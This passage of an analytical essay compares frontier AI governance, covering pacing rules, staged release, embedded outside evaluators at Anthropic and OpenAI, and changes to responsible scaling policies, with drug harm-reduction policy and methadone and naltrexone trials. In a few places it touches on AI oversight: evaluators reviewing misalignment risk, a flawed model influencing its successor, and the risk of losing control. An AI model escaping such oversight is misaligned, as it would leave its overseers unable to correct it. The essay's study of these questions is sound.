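1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess each frontier model when it starts to train it or use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
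2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models, and the government could block a release or an internal training run.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with the access of an employee would work inside each company, much as bank examiners do.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
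5. **Pacing.** An agency would block the training or deployment of models that passed a capability threshold without matching progress in safety and security.

States could go further than the federal law in most areas, and a company that complied with it could still be sued for negligence. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points.

In a second post, Parekh observes that the rules on testing and pacing together come close to requiring a licence to train, since an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. Amodei opposes a general halt, but the fifth rule is a conditional pause imposed on one company at a time. He and the more moderate supporters of a moratorium therefore disagree mainly about whether a government should stop training runs now and who has to prove what, and less about whether it should ever stop one.

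Each way of slowing AI has a weakness. Leicht distinguishes limits on inputs such as computing power, safety gates that a developer must pass before continuing, and limits on how much progress a developer can make at a time. Inputs are easy to measure, but companies can probably get around limits on them. In September, Amodei considered a cap on computing power. According to Parekh, he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, not just for going slowly. But a threshold works only if people can agree on when a model has crossed it.

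Anthropic adopted a version of the speed limit, a 14-day wait, before Congress had acted. The wait covers only research on making future models more capable, so safety and security teams can use a new model immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between the 14 days and Amodei's own figure of 60 to 90 days to the pressure on companies to keep up and satisfy investors. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may grow longer. Häggström's objection that such short waits add up to very little has some force, and the way the wait works makes its effect even smaller.

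Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. Suppose the old model makes research 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast. Waiting 14 days then sets research back by 14 × (2 − 1.6)/2, or about three days of progress at the new speed. Waiting 60 to 90 days would set it back by 12 to 18 days. Either wait therefore slows research only a little, unless each model is far better at research than the last.

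The wait may be more useful as time for inspection, before a flawed model can influence its successor, though 14 days is short for that too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published its first findings under a new access agreement with Anthropic three weeks after the company announced it. A similar inspection would fit within a 60-day wait.

At the same time, Anthropic took steps that did more to slow its own development. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company put off pre-training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their alignment and protect their weights from theft. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei says that no incident caused the delay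 and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is too slow. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

OpenAI published its own essay on the same day. According to Parekh, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which developers would raise only as they proved their safeguards. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September. But they proposed no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement.

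### GPT-2 in 2019

Staged release is older than any of these proposals. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. The company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so at first it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Irene Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI described the process in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

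Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse, tried to build a detector for the model's writing, and gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of articles the model had written. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the version half its size, which scored 6.72. An extremism research group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone. The company found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the versions already public.

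OpenAI became more willing to release the full model because one of these results showed that it was only slightly more convincing than the version people already had.

Other developers also affected the decision. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, then a student and now a campaigner for prohibiting superintelligence, built his own version and decided not to publish it after talking with people at OpenAI. Two graduate students at Brown University did publish theirs, and estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. OpenAI's caution had delayed the public release of a comparable model by roughly six months.

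GPT-2 provides only limited evidence for staged release. The Cornell researchers measured what readers thought of some articles, which is little evidence of how much harm the articles would do in circulation. Nobody compared places or groups with and without the model. Because OpenAI released the weights at each stage, it could not have reversed a stage that turned out badly. The release went smoothly, but it might have gone just as smoothly if OpenAI had published everything in February.

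The next year OpenAI offered GPT-3 through its own servers instead. It could then watch how people used the model and cut off customers who misused it, which meant it could reverse a stage of the release.

### Restricted releases in 2026

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April is the clearest recent case of test results changing how a model was released. Testing had shown how good the model was at hacking, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, who could look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had anything comparable.

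That advantage lasts only until somebody else releases a similar model. Leicht worries that an openly available equivalent will appear while defenders are still dealing with the effects of Mythos. Anthropic itself released a model of the same class to the public in June, only two months later, with a safeguard that diverts certain risky requests to a weaker model. The safeguard is a reasonable ground for wider access, but it is not evidence that the partners' use had done no harm.

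Scientific American reports that sceptics see such announcements as a business strategy, in which Anthropic draws regulators' attention to the frontier while racing towards it. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* dates Anthropic's draft filing for a stock-market flotation to early June, the same month as the public release. A company can have commercial reasons for caution and still be right about the danger, so doubts about Anthropic's motives don't show that its warnings are wrong. It is more informative to look at whether the company held back when its checks went badly.

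In the autumn, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, which delayed some launches, according to Constantin. These classifiers screen what people ask a model and what it answers. The company also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, the Straits Times reports. A delay at that stage can also guard against dangers that arise inside the company.

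So staged release has sometimes stopped as well as advanced. But Anthropic wrote the tests, ran most of them, and alone decides when the classifiers are good enough.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are supposed to correct that. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the information and report their conclusions. It also said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices.

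A few days after the announcement, METR published a review that it had agreed to write under the old terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. Under the new terms, METR sees far more, and Anthropic can still remove confidential information from its reports but can no longer veto them.

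METR used its new access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the Straits Times, it found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company's earlier judgement that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Around the same time, Anthropic said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

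At the end of the month the company announced the 14-day wait and the delay to its next model. The order of events suggests the assessment may have mattered, but Amodei presents both measures as precautions and doesn't attribute them to METR. Anthropic had the same data earlier and might have acted anyway.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR shared its main conclusions freely, and it could say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot judge whether METR chose the right one. Solaiman, who now runs policy at Hugging Face, said of the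 arrangement that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask them to delay publication. It is too early to tell whether a bad finding would change a decision.

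### Do voluntary limits hold?

Critics of managed deployment expect companies to loosen their own limits once those limits become expensive. Their best example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company set out capability levels and the safety measures each would require. It promised to pause training if a model's capabilities got ahead of those measures. In February 2026 it published a third version that dropped this promise as a general rule.

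Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had reached a given level. It had hoped that governments would turn such policies into law, but Washington had become more concerned with competitiveness. One company might be unable to achieve the strongest security measures in the old policy without a government's help. If careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe.

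METR's later disagreement with the company about the July models supports the complaint about unclear tests, because it shows that two competent groups can look at similar evidence and differ on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Still, Anthropic could have responded to that ambiguity by promising to stop in doubtful cases, and it chose to keep more freedom to continue. With its argument about rivals, Anthropic largely concedes the critics' point, because the argument means that it will not accept the full disadvantage of a limit that its competitors have not accepted.

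The company replaced the old promise with regular public Risk Reports, a published set of safety goals, and a separate list of measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It also said it would delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The leading companies are at most a few months apart, so it will seldom be obvious that the company is in the lead.

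Competition had mixed effects in 2026, though. Nine months after weakening the policy, Anthropic delayed a model, held back releases and moved some of its best capabilities researchers to safety, all within weeks of its stock-market debut. Its shares were up about 8% early on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is poor evidence of how investors judged these steps. The steps are also voluntary. Parekh notes that Amodei describes them as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could withdraw them as it withdrew the earlier promise.

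Amodei wants Congress to make such rules binding on everyone, which would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful. He recommends a wait of at least 60 days if all frontier companies must wait, but his own company accepts only 14 days when it waits alone. The difference gives a rough idea of how large he thinks that disadvantage is.

Legislation alone would not answer the harder question of what evidence should make a developer stop. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In its 2023 policy, the company tried to specify in advance which capabilities would require a pause if certain protections were not in place. Now that this commitment is gone, people outside Anthropic can't tell what test result would lead it to stop.

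## Whether the two disputes share a structure

Under managed deployment, AI work continues unless someone finds a reason to stop it. Harm reduction also starts from an activity that is happening anyway. The arguments for the two policies therefore look alike, as do the objections, but only one of the five main premises matches closely. Much of the difference arises because drug treatment acts on users, while a moratorium would act on producers.

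People who want to halt AI hope to reduce harm, as do police who arrest drug dealers, so that aim does not set managed deployment apart. In *The Ethics of Harm Reduction*, Kleinig (2008) identifies the distinguishing feature of harm reduction as letting people get help without first giving up the activity. Managed deployment fits that description, but it could still prevent less harm than a moratorium. The National Academies' chapter on tobacco policy, *Principles of Harm Reduction*, notes that it is usually impossible to know in advance which policy will reduce harm most. The most effective policy may be one aimed only at abstinence.

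### Who has compared AI with drugs

Most writers who borrow from drug policy apply it to people who use AI. Aniefuna (2025), in *Prohibition Didn’t Stop Alcohol Use. Will It Work With AI?*, compares school bans on chatbots with the American ban on alcohol. Aniefuna's team at EdSurge, an education news site, spoke with 17 teachers in autumn 2024 and asked some of them to plan lessons with AI. Some of their schools had blocked chatbots, but the teachers soon found ways round the blocks. Aniefuna argues that pupils do the same, so schools should teach them to use chatbots responsibly. The workarounds show that people can get past a block, but the team did not measure whether blocks reduce use.

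AI School Librarian's *The False Choice We Keep Making About AI* adds that when adults refuse to discuss AI, students keep using it but stop talking to them about it. Amsterdam sent out its methadone buses to avoid a similar loss of contact with drug users.

Others write about abstinence from AI as a personal choice, not about whether anyone should train a more capable model. The post *Generative AI vegetarianism* (2026) lists reasons for abstaining, including damage to Wikipedia and open-source projects, dependence on one supplier, and how easily organisations can hide behind the software when they make harmful decisions. In *Refusing (to let go of) AI*, Gray (2026), a librarian who is also deeply opposed to AI, doubts that refusing it will persuade many colleagues. *Abstinence is not an AI strategy* (Downes, 2026) summarises a compromise by Christyl Lucille Murray, in which learners first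 work through a problem together and then ask AI to check their thinking. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) reject the middle ground because they think people who defend "responsible" use end up defending the companies as well.

Wagner and colleagues apply harm reduction to AI governance, but to the choice between statutes and soft law, meaning standards and guidelines that are often voluntary. Statutes carry penalties but soon fall out of date, while soft law adapts quickly but is hard to enforce. They would start with soft law and then tie it to binding rules, much as American regulators already rely on a private body's accreditation standards for health care facilities. AI development continues under either option. Wagner and colleagues mention a possible existential threat, but they concentrate on less extreme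 harms, such as wider health inequalities. Their harm reduction principle could still apply to a moratorium, since a global treaty may be an ideal that nobody can put into practice. It would then favour managed deployment only if that reduced the harm in question.

One commenter in an online debate compared an AI ban to the drug war. The commenter argued that governments could easily find large companies with huge stocks of chips, but not small groups around the world improving models whose weights are already public. Citing Michael Pollan's account of how prohibition led growers to breed cannabis that was stronger by weight, the commenter predicted that limits on chips would push developers towards more efficient software. This resembles Leahy and Alfour's objection to banning data centres, although they want to ban superintelligence and the commenter was arguing against prohibition.

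### Users, laws and producers

Abstinence is one person's conduct, prohibition is a law, and a moratorium on training is a control on producers. Evidence about one of these may have little bearing on the others. A trial in which patients do better on methadone than after withdrawal compares two treatments under the same drug laws. It can't show whether a government should ban heroin, much less whether it should stop companies from training new models.

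A moratorium need not require users to abstain from anything, so someone could use a chatbot every day and consistently support one. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recounts that people who debated a pause in 2023 agreed on little, but broadly accepted that it would mean banning frontier models, for example those trained with more computing power than GPT-4. Smaller models could continue. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a ban on advanced research need not take away today's chatbots.

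The nearest counterpart in drug policy is an attempt to cut off supply, such as American programmes to reduce cocaine production in Latin America. The bill to stop the construction of data centres, which Leicht opposes, would restrict something producers need, much as governments restrict the chemicals used to make drugs. Yudkowsky and Soares would also limit possession. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they suggest making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100 chips, a powerful type from 2024. Nine would cost at least $270,000, so this would affect far fewer people than a law against possessing cannabis.

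Managed deployment is more like a tobacco company selling a less harmful cigarette than like a needle exchange, because an AI company sells the models it makes safer, while the staff of an exchange do not sell heroin. For products like the cigarette, the National Academies advise regulators to worry more about accepting one that isn't safer than about rejecting one that is. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer would have to show that its safeguards worked before using them to justify a release.

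The tobacco comparison also raises the question of who is asking for harm reduction. Marlatt's *Harm Reduction* (1996) lists among the approach's basic assumptions that it grew out of advocacy by drug users. Dutch users formed a kind of trade union in Rotterdam in 1980, and similar groups consulted with officials about methadone, syringes, policing and housing. By contrast, AI companies proposed much of managed deployment. Jim McCambridge and colleagues have warned that the alcohol industry may be taking over the idea of harm reduction for its own purposes. AI companies' interest in selling their products is a reason to have outsiders check their safeguards, though it doesn't make those safeguards useless.

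### The arguments side by side

The table compares three premises used to support harm reduction and two objections to it with their counterparts in the AI dispute. A match means the reasoning is similar, whether or not the premise is true.

| Premise | Drug policy | Frontier AI | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activity will continue | Many people relapse after withdrawal | Rivals will carry on if one developer stops | Partial |
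| Harm per unit can fall | Clean needles prevent infections | Safeguards block dangerous uses | Close, for misuse |
| Insisting on zero drives it out of sight | Users avoid clinics and police | Research goes underground or abroad | Partial |
| Help signals approval | Free needles make drug use look acceptable | Official tests make a model look safe | Partial |
| Some acts should stop, not become safer | Drug use is wrong in itself | Nobody should build what might kill everyone | None, for most supporters |

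Drug use continues largely because people are dependent on drugs, while AI development continues largely because companies and countries compete. Competitors can sometimes agree to stop together, whereas an agreement among heroin users would not end their dependence. There are also few enough frontier developers for governments to monitor them. When an AI company says development will continue, it is partly predicting its own behaviour. If one leading company paused first, as Irving proposes, that would test whether the others would continue.

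The two disputes are most alike in that managed deployment and harm reduction both try to make each use less harmful. When Fable 5 sends a risky request about hacking to a weaker model, the user can carry on but is less likely to do damage, much as a person with a clean needle can inject with less risk of HIV. The comparison is weaker for the danger that people will lose control of an AI, because a safeguard that works against ordinary users might not work against a much more capable model.

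Kleinig argues that compulsion is likely to push illegal drug use further underground. Even a voluntary programme needs some understanding with the police, like the one in Merseyside, so that people can use it without fear of arrest. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* predicts that a pause would push AI research underground and into countries with looser rules. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some researchers might form an underground network to share results. But tens of thousands of chips are much harder to hide than a syringe, at least while frontier training needs that many. A company can also legally keep AI out of public view by using it only internally, so a rule covering only public release would miss it.

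George W. Bush made the objection about approval while running for president in 2000, saying that needle exchanges "signal nothing but abdication" and that children deserved a clear message. The psychologist Robert MacCoun, in *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), attributes such opposition partly to real trade-offs, since safer drug use might attract more users, and partly to symbolic concerns.

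Bender and Muldowney make a similar complaint about people who say that AI is dangerous in general but that they know how to use it carefully. They argue that such people set a risky example and cannot be sure that they are safe themselves. Westover's fear that auditors would approve dangerous work under pressure is more serious. A safety approval could give a company legal permission to release a model, whereas a needle exchange does not make it legal to inject heroin. The approval would also reassure customers and investors. So if the tests are weak, the objection is stronger for AI than for needle exchanges.

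### Wrong because it is harmful, or wrong anyway

Some people oppose harm reduction because they think it helps others do something wrong. Cato Unbound's *There’s a lot of agreement around harm reduction* (2019) calls this view catastrophically mistaken, but warns fellow supporters that repeatedly calling harm reduction evidence-based will not answer it.

MacCoun (2012), in *Moral Outrage and Opposition to Harm Reduction*, describes an imaginary drug called Rhapsodol. It produces half an hour of beautiful mental images and love for all living creatures, works only if the user keeps still, and leaves no lasting effects. Even in Berkeley, some people who heard the description found the drug objectionable or wanted to ban it. MacCoun suggests asking opponents of harm reduction three questions, going on to the next only if they answer yes:

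1. Would you still oppose the measure if it reduced total harm?
2. Would you oppose it if it reduced harm without increasing use?
3. Would you oppose drug use even if it were completely harmless?

Telephone surveys of Californians suggested that moral feelings strongly affect whether people support making a risky activity safer. In 2004, half of those asked about heroin favoured clean needles, while 86% of those asked about skateboarding favoured safer parks. In a second survey, covering other activities as well, people who called an activity immoral, disgusting, irresponsible or dangerous were more likely to prefer stopping it to making it safer. Disgust was the best predictor of the four. People's views on whether the activity was harmless made no clear difference once MacCoun controlled for their other answers.

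MacCoun then looked for a case in which liberals would reject harm reduction. Fifty-eight public policy students, most of them liberal, answered questions about either heroin or female genital cutting. Those asked about heroin preferred needle exchange over trying to stop heroin use, but those asked about cutting preferred trying to stop the practice over offering a mostly symbolic procedure that would draw a drop or two of blood. Moral outrage statistically accounted for much of the difference. The sample was small, and the cases differ because parents impose cutting on girls who have not chosen it. Still, the result suggests that people who support harm reduction for drugs do not support it for everything.

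If MacCoun asked his third question about superintelligence, many supporters of an AI moratorium would answer no. Lifland and Westover, for example, would end their halts once people knew how to build such systems safely. Even Häggström, who considers the duty to stop unconditional, applies it only to a company on course to destroy the world. Someone who thought people should never create minds superior to their own, even safe ones, would be closer to the person who objects to Rhapsodol.

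Some moral opposition to drugs also depends on harm. Researchers writing in Scientific American surveyed more than 1,000 Americans and found that some people's moral objections rested on the harm an activity caused. Making the activity safer could make it more acceptable to them. Most supporters of a moratorium resemble this group, so they should be easier to persuade with evidence than people who think drug use is wrong in itself. But researchers can't safely get some of the evidence they would need.

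### Total harm

MacCoun's 1998 article describes three ways of dealing with a risky activity. A government can try to get fewer people to do it, get them to do it less, or make it less harmful when they do it. These correspond roughly to a moratorium, pacing and managed deployment, and a government can combine them. MacCoun connected them in a formula, which he and Peter Reuter used again in a 2001 book. It multiplies the number of users by the amount each uses and the average harm per use, then adds up the different types of harm. In its simplest form:

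total harm = amount of activity × harm per unit

Reuter and Jonathan Caulkins had already stated the idea in 1995. As Marlatt quotes them, they wanted governments to accept any policy expected to reduce total harm, regardless of its effect on the amount of drug use. Many advocates of harm reduction don't go that far. According to Kleinig, they generally concede that a large increase in drug use would count against a measure even if total harm fell.

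Suppose 100 people use something and each suffers 10 units of harm, for a total of 1,000. If safeguards cut the harm to 6 units each and use stays the same, the total falls to 600. The safeguards reduce total harm unless use grows by about 67% or more, to roughly 167 people.

A ban might double the harm to each person who carries on using, to 20 units, perhaps because they have to buy from criminals and avoid doctors. It would leave less total harm than doing nothing if fewer than 50 of the original 100 people carried on. The safeguards would leave 600 units, so the ban would leave less harm than they do only if fewer than 30 people carried on. If the safeguards attracted 20% more users, they would leave 720 units, and that threshold would rise to 36 people.

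The amount of activity and the harm per unit can affect each other. The National Academies list three ways a safer product could increase use: more people may start, fewer may quit, and more former users may relapse. Economists have modelled this in *Harm Reduction: When Does It Improve Health, and When Does it Backfire?*, which considers e-cigarettes and methadone among other substitutes. Similarly, a company that had avoided AI chatbots might start using them because it trusted their safeguards.

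### Adding catastrophe and benefits

Average harm per user doesn't account for a disaster that would affect everyone at once. To include one, we add its probability times the loss it would cause to the total harm. We can also subtract benefits. The table continues the invented case, assuming that a catastrophe would cause 100,000 units of harm and has a 1% probability under safeguards. In the last row, each user gains 8 units of benefit and there is no risk of catastrophe.

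| Case | Safeguards, 100 users | Ban | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday harm only; the ban leaves 40 users | 600 | 800 | Safeguards |
| The same, but the ban cuts the risk of catastrophe to 0.2% | 1,600 | 1,000 | Ban |
| Everyday harm only; the ban leaves 20 users | 600 | 400 | Ban |
| The same, but the ban raises the risk of catastrophe to 1.5% | 1,600 | 1,900 | Safeguards |
| Everyday harm minus benefits; the ban leaves 20 users | −200 | 240 | Safeguards |

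A risk of catastrophe can favour either policy. A ban reduces that risk if it stops dangerous training, but may increase it if less careful developers take over. With these figures, a difference of 0.2 percentage points in the risk cancels out 200 units of everyday harm. The larger the possible loss, the less everyday harm matters. Yudkowsky and Soares reason this way about limits on chips, saying that a limit set too low would hamper a few people's projects, while one set too high would mean that everyone dies. But this supports a strict limit only if the limit lowers the risk, which people who fear underground development dispute.

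Growth in use can also be good overall once benefits are counted. If use doubled to 200 people under the safeguards, total harm would be 1,200, more than the original 1,000. But each user would gain 8 units and lose 6, so each added user would increase the net benefit. For AI, these benefits might include earlier cures for disease. A moratorium that left existing models alone would forgo only the benefits of more capable ones, so the last row of the table overstates the loss from such a moratorium.

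The unit of activity also matters. Everyday misuse depends mainly on how many people use a model and what for, but the risk of losing control may depend more on how many new generations of models developers build. If each generation carries an independent risk p, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n generations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten generations at 1% each give a chance of about 9.6%. If better safeguards halved the risk per generation but encouraged developers to build twenty, the chance would still be about 9.5%.

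Finally, people have to decide which harms to count. Kleinig criticises a 2002 Australian report that compared the cost of needle programmes with the cost of treating HIV and hepatitis C. The comparison favoured the programmes but left out much of what drug users themselves needed, and the government funded the programmes on that basis. An AI company could make the same mistake by counting only the misuse it detects on its own servers. Reported harm might then fall while the company's next model made a loss of control more likely.

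Choosing between safeguards and a ban therefore depends on the benefits at stake and on four other questions:

- how far safeguards reduce harm per unit, which for drugs comes under "What randomised trials settled about maintenance and abstinence"
- how much the activity grows once it is safer, under "Whether reducing harm encourages the activity"
- how much activity a ban leaves and how harmful that activity is, under "What bans leave behind, for drugs and for AI"
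- how each policy changes the risk of catastrophe, under "Where the comparison breaks down"

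## What randomised trials settled about maintenance and abstinence

Methadone is the best-researched treatment for heroin dependence, and trials in Asia, Australia, Europe and North America have found the same main effects. People stay in treatment longer and use less heroin if doctors keep prescribing them an opioid than if doctors withdraw it. So treatment can reduce harm to users even if they never give up opioids. But the trials don't establish that maintenance beats abstinence. They were too small to show whether maintenance prevents deaths, and very few participants completed a drug-free programme that researchers could compare it with.

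### Continuing the prescription or withdrawing it

In 1979, Newman and Whitehill published one of the most careful trials. They recruited 100 men in Hong Kong who had been dependent on heroin for at least four years, and stabilised them all in hospital on 60 milligrams of methadone a day. Half then stayed on methadone, at an average of 97 milligrams a day. The other half had their dose reduced by 1 milligram a day to zero and then took a placebo. Only the pharmacist knew which men were getting methadone, although those whose methadone had run out may well have guessed.

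The Cochrane review *Methadone maintenance therapy versus no opioid replacement therapy for opioid dependence* (Mattick, Breen and colleagues, 2009) combines this trial with ten others. Cochrane reviews gather all the trials on a question and analyse them by rules fixed in advance. At the follow-up the review uses, 38 of the 50 men on methadone in this trial were still in treatment, against 5 of the 50 on placebo. Three men in the methadone group and one in the placebo group died, far too few to show a difference either way.

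Sees and colleagues (2000) compared methadone maintenance with a stronger alternative than a placebo, a slow withdrawal with extra help. Sharon Hall, who led the study, told her university (UCSF, 2000) that her team wanted to find an alternative to maintenance that worked as well. They assigned 91 people to methadone for 14 months. Another 88 received methadone for 120 days and then falling doses for 60 days, with more therapy than the maintenance group and an offer of counselling and practical support afterwards.

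At 180 days, 78 of the 91 maintenance patients were still in treatment, but only 18 of the 88 withdrawal patients were. That gap partly reflects the design, because about half the withdrawal group stayed at least 174 days, until the methadone had almost run out, and many then left. Maintenance patients used less heroin. In any given month, at least half the patients in each group still used it, but on far fewer days than before. Maintenance patients also took fewer drug-related risks of HIV infection. The groups did not differ in employment, family life or drinking.

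NIDA (2000), the American government's drug research institute, adds that 77 of the 91 maintenance patients were still in the study after a year, compared with 57 of the 88 others. The researchers had lost touch with about 15% of the maintenance group and 35% of the other group. If the people they lost were doing badly, the advantage of maintenance was larger than they measured.

The most dramatic result came from a Stockholm trial of buprenorphine, which acts on the same receptors as heroin but only partly activates them. Kakko and colleagues (2003) reported the trial in *1-year retention and social function after buprenorphine-assisted relapse prevention treatment*. Their 40 patients did not qualify for methadone under Swedish rules, which required at least four years of documented heroin use and three failed attempts at abstinence-oriented treatment. Half took buprenorphine daily for a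 year. The others took it in falling doses for six days and then a placebo. Everyone had group therapy, weekly counselling and supervised urine tests three times a week, so the placebo group received a fairly intensive drug-free programme.

In a trial with 20 people in each group, 75% of the buprenorphine group were still in treatment after a year, and nobody in the placebo group was. About three-quarters of the urine tests from patients who stayed on buprenorphine showed no illicit drugs. If everyone who left had gone back to drugs, the figure for the whole buprenorphine group would be closer to 56%, still far better than the placebo group's result. BioWorld (2003) reported that nobody on buprenorphine died, while several people in the placebo group did. With groups this small, chance may partly explain the difference in deaths, but it can't plausibly explain the difference in retention.

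### Detoxification followed by naltrexone

Abstinence has a better chance with naltrexone. The drug blocks the opioid receptors, so a patient who takes heroin feels little or nothing, and it causes no physical dependence. Someone taking only naltrexone is abstinent from opioids in the strict sense. But patients must stop taking opioids several days before the first dose, or naltrexone will bring on withdrawal.

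*Comparative effectiveness of extended-release naltrexone versus buprenorphine-naloxone* (Lee, Nunes and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of 570 people recruited from eight American detoxification units. The researchers assigned 283 to monthly naltrexone injections and 287 to daily buprenorphine, and followed them for 24 weeks. The main endpoint was relapse, defined as a week of daily opioid use or four consecutive weeks with some use.

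Only 72% of the naltrexone group managed to start the drug, compared with 94% of the buprenorphine group. Of everyone assigned to naltrexone, 65% relapsed, compared with 57% of those assigned to buprenorphine. Most or all of that difference came from the 79 people in the naltrexone group who never received a first injection, 70 of whom relapsed almost immediately. Among people who did start their medication, 52% relapsed on naltrexone and 56% on buprenorphine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

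A health service deciding what to offer people who arrive still using heroin should compare everyone assigned to each treatment, and on that basis buprenorphine did better. Someone who has already completed detoxification might reasonably compare only the people who started treatment. That comparison is less reliable because it leaves out 28% of one group and only 6% of the other, and those who couldn't start were probably among the least stable.

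The quality of detoxification also mattered. At a short-stay unit that used methadone to ease withdrawal, 52% of the naltrexone group started the drug. At a unit with longer stays and no opioids, 95% did. Norwegian researchers, whom Lee and colleagues discuss, assigned patients to naltrexone or buprenorphine only after most of the detoxification was over, and found naltrexone no worse. Abstinence with naltrexone can therefore work well for people who get through withdrawal, and better detoxification can help more people get through it.

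Lee and colleagues counted a missing urine sample as positive, so four missing samples in a row counted as a relapse. This rule accounted for 132 of the 185 relapses on naltrexone and 88 of the 163 on buprenorphine. Without those cases, 53 people relapsed on naltrexone and 75 on buprenorphine, which reverses the order. The main result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that people who missed their tests had relapsed. That assumption is sensible, because people who drop out of an addiction trial have usually gone back to using. More of the naltrexone group dropped out, so the reversed order doesn't show that naltrexone is the better drug.

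Fifteen people assigned to naltrexone and eight assigned to buprenorphine overdosed at least once. Two in the naltrexone group and three in the buprenorphine group died of an overdose. These differences could be due to chance, and nearly all the overdoses happened to people who had failed to start their medication or had stopped taking it.

Evidence also favours naltrexone over usual treatment. *Opioid-related treatment, interventions, and outcomes among incarcerated persons*, a review of studies of prisoners, found that 43% of people given naltrexone after prison relapsed, compared with 64% of those given usual treatment.

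### Prescribed heroin

Some people keep injecting street heroin even on a good dose of methadone. Several countries have tried giving them pharmaceutical heroin under supervision in a clinic. Trials of this treatment compare one opioid with another, so they show what to do when methadone fails but not whether abstinence would be better.

*The Swiss heroin trials* (Farrell and Hall, 1998) describes the first evaluation, which began in Switzerland in 1992 and eventually included 1,035 people. Patients' health improved, and they committed fewer crimes and used fewer illicit drugs. But most of the research was observational, with no randomly chosen control group. *NAOMI*, an article about a later Canadian trial of that name, reports that a World Health Organization panel accepted in 1999 that patients had improved, but could not tell whether the heroin or the counselling and other services had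 helped them.

Perneger and colleagues (1998) ran one small randomised trial in Geneva, reported in *Randomised trial of heroin maintenance programme*. They assigned 27 people to heroin and 24 to any conventional treatment, usually methadone. All were in poor health, lived on the margins of society and had failed in at least two earlier treatments. Street heroin use fell much more in the heroin group. However, the programme also gave these patients health and social services, so the trial did not remove the panel's doubt.

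Dutch researchers dealt with much of this problem by offering psychosocial help to everyone. Van den Brink and colleagues (2003), in *Medical prescription of heroin to treatment resistant heroin addicts*, ran two trials, one of inhaled heroin and one of injected heroin, in six cities with 549 people who had not done well enough on methadone. In each trial, some patients received heroin as well as methadone for a year, while others continued on methadone alone. *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy*, an article on the ethics of heroin treatment, reports that 49.7% of the heroin group in the inhaling trial improved enough to count as responders, against 26.9% on methadone alone. In the injecting trial the figures were 55.5% and 31.2%. Doctors would therefore have to prescribe heroin to about four such patients for one more to respond. Serious medical problems were about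 equally common in both groups.

When the year ended, the researchers stopped the heroin, and 94 of the 115 people who had responded to it quickly got worse. This is weaker evidence that heroin had caused the improvement than it first appears. *Prescription of heroin to treatment resistant heroin addicts*, a 2004 letter to the BMJ, points out that these patients knew they had a fair chance of getting heroin again if they deteriorated. Some may have exaggerated their problems, or had less reason to avoid them. This objection does not account for the earlier difference between the groups.

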